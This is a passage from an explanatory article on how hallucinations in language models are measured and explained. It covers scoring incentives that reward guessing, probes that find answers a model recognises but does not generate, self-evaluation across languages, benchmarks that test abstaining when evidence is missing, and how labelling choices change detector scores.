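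Further training can remove the errors instead. If the birthday model learns to answer "I don't know" about the 200 people, its error rate falls to zero. Its err_iiv is still 10%, because the right dates still get too little probability, but all of its output is now above the threshold, compared with 80% of the training text. The difference, δ, is 20%, so the bound drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that uses a list of known answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

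The errors in Is-It-Valid are also random, whereas the falsehood in a matched pair is chosen and often hard to detect, so doubling a checker's error rate on matched pairs does not give a hallucination rate. Doubling would put checkers A and B, which both misclassify 35% of claims, at about 70%, and it would put a program that calls everything false at 100%, even though that program generates no statements. The both-correct rate is even less suitable, because B's can be anywhere from 30% to 65% while its error rate stays the same.

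For a question with one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, which shows that some errors come from a model's design rather than from missing facts. Their example is an old type of model that predicts each word from only the previous two. It makes the same predictions after "She lost it completely out of" as after "He lost it completely out of", so it is wrong at least half the time when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind".

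### Why a model may guess when it could abstain

A model can be good at identifying which of its answers are doubtful and still give them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for one author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

They blame the way developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others:

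| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without a penalty | Score if an error costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 40 |
| Abstains when unsure | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

If the model assigns 100% confidence to the answers it has learned and 25% to its guesses, its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.93. It still hallucinates on 30 questions if it follows the scoring rule. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

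Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a target of 90%, an error costs nine points. Kalai and colleagues want established tests to adopt this rule, because a few special hallucination tests would not outweigh the many others that reward guessing. Theirs is an argument about incentives, and they did not train a model under the new rule to see how much it helps.

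When a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, abstaining also means withholding right answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROCs for separating a model's right answers from its wrong ones mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model had to withhold 52% of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%, and it became negligible only at 0.95 or more. These figures depend on the simulated confidence scores, but they help explain why a developer might prefer a model that guesses.

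### Answers a model can rank but does not give

A model can also fail to produce an answer it can recognise. To measure this, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs every correct answer to a question with every incorrect one. It defines the model's knowledge, K, as the share of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. K resembles AUROC, but it compares only answers to the same question and gives no credit for ties.

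The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question by random sampling, plus one by choosing the most likely next token at each step. If the known right answer was missing, the researchers added it. Another model marked the answers.

The researchers compared two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities that a model assigns to words: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls the answer true. The internal score came from a probe that the researchers had trained on the model's internal activity, using separate questions.

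The probe gave a higher K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was 40% higher on average, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at checking answers than at generating them even without the probe.

Gemma's answers to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" illustrate the method. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. With two correct and four incorrect candidates, there are eight pairs:

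| Score | Highest-ranked answer | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| Adjusted for length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| P(True) | Volvo Buses and BMW Group (tied) | 5 of 8 |
| Probe | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, although it sometimes generated "Volvo". The probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected every candidate, including both correct ones.

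For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, including that the model had generated no correct answer in any wording. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers also added the missing right answers, but users could not do this without already knowing those answers.

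These results show that the models contained information about the right answer, but not that they could use it, because the information was read by a probe trained on labelled examples. In the most striking cases, the right answer was also the only candidate the model hadn't generated, so it may have stood out for that reason instead. A single wrong label can also turn a perfect ranking into an imperfect one, or the reverse. Still, a good score on supplied answers is weak evidence that a model will produce the right answer to an open question.

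### When models judge their own answers

P(True) can also measure how well a model spots its own mistakes. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, had ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answer questions in six languages and then recorded each model's P(True) for its own answers. These are averages over the models and languages:

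| Question set | Right answers | AUROC of P(True) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 31.6% | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| LSQA (questions about particular cultures) | 51.1% | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| MMMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 52.3% | 0.69 | 0.37 |

On TriviaQA, the models answered the fewest questions correctly but were best at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues caution that the three sets differ in too many ways to identify the cause. One possibility is that lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions, and a model's confidence should be no higher for a lucky guess than for an unlucky one.

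Estimating how often a model would mislead its users requires both columns. If the models answered everything, they would be wrong 68% of the time on TriviaQA and 48% on MMMLU. If they instead withheld their least confident answers until they had lost half of the right ones, then under the equal-variance model about 29% of the remaining answers would be wrong on TriviaQA and 30% on MMMLU. The models' better discrimination on TriviaQA would almost exactly make up for their poorer knowledge there.

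Yeom and colleagues also varied the language of the question, the answer and the request for a verdict. Changing only the language of the request left the answers untouched and changed the average AUROC by at most 0.02, but it shifted the calibration error by up to 0.04. The P(True) of a single answer could change far more. One correct answer in French got 1.00 when the request was in English or French and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. A rule such as "answer only if P(True) is above 0.8" may therefore give different results for users who write in different languages.

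### The same question with and without the evidence

In many applications, a model has to answer from a document and should abstain if the answer isn't there. Zhang and colleagues designed PFaithBench, released in October 2026, to test this with 3,344 pairs of examples. Each pair has the same question in both examples, once with a text that contains enough information to answer it and once with a text that lacks a key detail. To create the incomplete texts, the researchers replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one for some questions. For others, a language model removed the detail or made it vague, and two postgraduate students checked the result.

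Over-answering is the share of insufficient texts for which a model answers anyway. Over-abstention is the share of sufficient texts for which it declines to answer. There are also two pair accuracies:

- Decision accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model answers with the sufficient text and abstains with the insufficient one.
- Strict accuracy also requires the answer to be correct.

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. The first three in this table had the highest strict accuracy, and the others show how errors can differ:

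| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Decision accuracy | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B, reasoning on | 17.3% | 8.6% | 74.7% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 69.9% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 66.8% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning off | 27.9% | 6.4% | 66.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, reasoning on | 56.6% | 2.1% | 41.7% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 41.7% | 32.4% |

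The last two models have the same decision accuracy, but Qwen3.6 answers too often and Olmo 3 7B too rarely. If the test had included only sufficient texts, Qwen3.6 with reasoning would have ranked first, with 81.4% of those questions answered correctly. Over-answering was more common than under-answering for 34 of the 39 models.

Decision accuracy is a both-correct rate, so the rule from matched claims applies. Decision accuracy minus the share of pairs in which both decisions are wrong equals 100% minus the over-answering rate minus the over-abstention rate. For all six models in the table, both decisions are wrong in less than 3% of pairs. The models almost never answered without the evidence and then abstained with it; they failed by answering both times or abstaining both times.

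Over-answering is not always hallucination in the sense of a plausible falsehood, because the models were told to use only the text, and a true answer from memory counts as an error. Relying on memory led to wrong answers when a text had been altered to contradict real-world facts and the model was supposed to follow it. Strict accuracy for Qwen3.5 9B was 79.9% with the original texts but 48.2% with the altered ones.

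Zhang and colleagues also trained several models with rewards for answering and abstaining at the right times, and the results give some support to the argument about incentives. Two Llama models trained only on sufficient texts answered every question, whether or not the evidence was there. Training on a balanced mix of sufficient and insufficient texts worked much better, but only if both kinds came from the same sources. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to answer questions that require several passages and to abstain on simpler ones, it over-answered 63% of the former and abstained on 62% of the latter, apparently because it had learned to recognise the type of question. Training on pairs removed that clue and raised its strict accuracy from 30.0% to 61.0% on the multi-passage questions and from 39.5% to 75.3% on the simpler ones.

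### What counts as a hallucination?

Many researchers build detectors, programs that give each of a model's answers a doubt score. To calculate a detector's AUROC, they need labels showing which answers are hallucinations, and different labels can change the result considerably.

A common shortcut is to compare words. If an answer shares too few words with a short reference answer, it counts as a hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) replaced these labels with verdicts from GPT-4o mini, which agreed much better with people on a sample of 200 answers. The table shows three detectors on Mistral 7B's answers to questions that people had typed into Google:

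| Detector | AUROC with word-overlap labels | AUROC with GPT-4o mini's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| eRank (based on internal activity) | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The best detector under one set of labels was not the best under the other. Perplexity's score fell by 31% from its original value, though the paper reports the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. Some scores rose, mostly with Llama's answers. Answer length explains part of the problem, because a long correct answer has little overlap with a short reference. A detector that only responds to length can therefore look good, and simple measures of length did about as well as some of the sophisticated detectors.

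Evaluators also need a rule for labelling abstentions. *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination, while *CHORD* (2026), which describes another detector, groups abstentions with correct answers. Suppose a model gives 50 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 replies of "I don't know", and a detector gives the abstentions the highest doubt scores, then the wrong answers, then the right ones. The detector's AUROC is 1.00 if abstentions count as hallucinations and 0.71 if they are grouped with correct answers.

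Even a capable judge has to be told explicitly what counts as a hallucination. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and a model replies "Canberra, founded in 1913". The date is right, but the reference does not mention it. A judge checking for support from the reference will call this a hallucination, but a judge checking for factual correctness will not. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) compared the two criteria on 900 answers that a person had checked for factual errors. Of Mistral 7B's 300 answers, 153 contained an error. When the prompt asked about support from the reference, GPT-5.4 caught all 153 but also flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers. When the prompt asked about factual correctness, it caught 136 of the 153 and flagged 40 of the correct answers.

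The first prompt made GPT-5.4 almost always answer "false", giving it a balanced accuracy of 51%, compared with 81% for the second. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 28 correct answers with the first prompt and 24 with the second. A stronger judge therefore doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, and two strong judges can respond differently to the same instruction. Valjakka and colleagues did not measure how the change would affect detectors' AUROCs. They accept that support from a source is the right criterion for tasks such as summarising a document.

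Yona and colleagues propose a third definition, which counts only confident errors as hallucinations, so "Possibly Sydney, but I'm not sure" would be an error but not a hallucination. This definition rewards honest uncertainty, but a model could avoid every hallucination by hedging every answer. Yona and colleagues therefore require each hedge to match how uncertain the model is about that answer.

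### From a test score to a hallucination rate

To estimate how often a model hallucinates in use, a tester has to let it write its own answers to the kinds of questions its users ask. Some of these questions should have no answer the model could know or find. The model also needs the same instructions and tools as in the real product. Search can supply missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues note that a scoring rule that rewards guessing still rewards it when the search fails.

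The tester should then count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, because a hallucination rate can be a share of all questions or only of those the model answered. On the Wikipedia questions in HalluLens, Llama 3.1 8B gave wrong answers to about 8% of all questions and GPT-4o to 43%. Of the questions they answered, they got 49% and 45% wrong, respectively. The first rate measures how often a user who asks a question gets a false answer, and the second measures how often an answer is false once the model has given one.

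When answers are long, testers need to count the false claims as well as the answers that contain them. If 2% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent, 36% of its 22-claim answers will contain at least one false claim. Testers also need to state which definition of hallucination the labels follow and have people check a sample of the labels, including some for answers that the automatic judge accepted.

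Matched pairs can help explain the errors. If a model gives a wrong answer to an open question, the tester can ask it to judge that answer and the right one separately. A model that rejects its own answer and accepts the right one has a problem with producing or choosing answers, and better sampling or a reward for abstaining may help. If it accepts both or rejects both, the tester has to compare its doubt scores to see whether it ranks the right answer higher. A model that doesn't rank the right answer higher probably needs the missing fact, from further training or a search.
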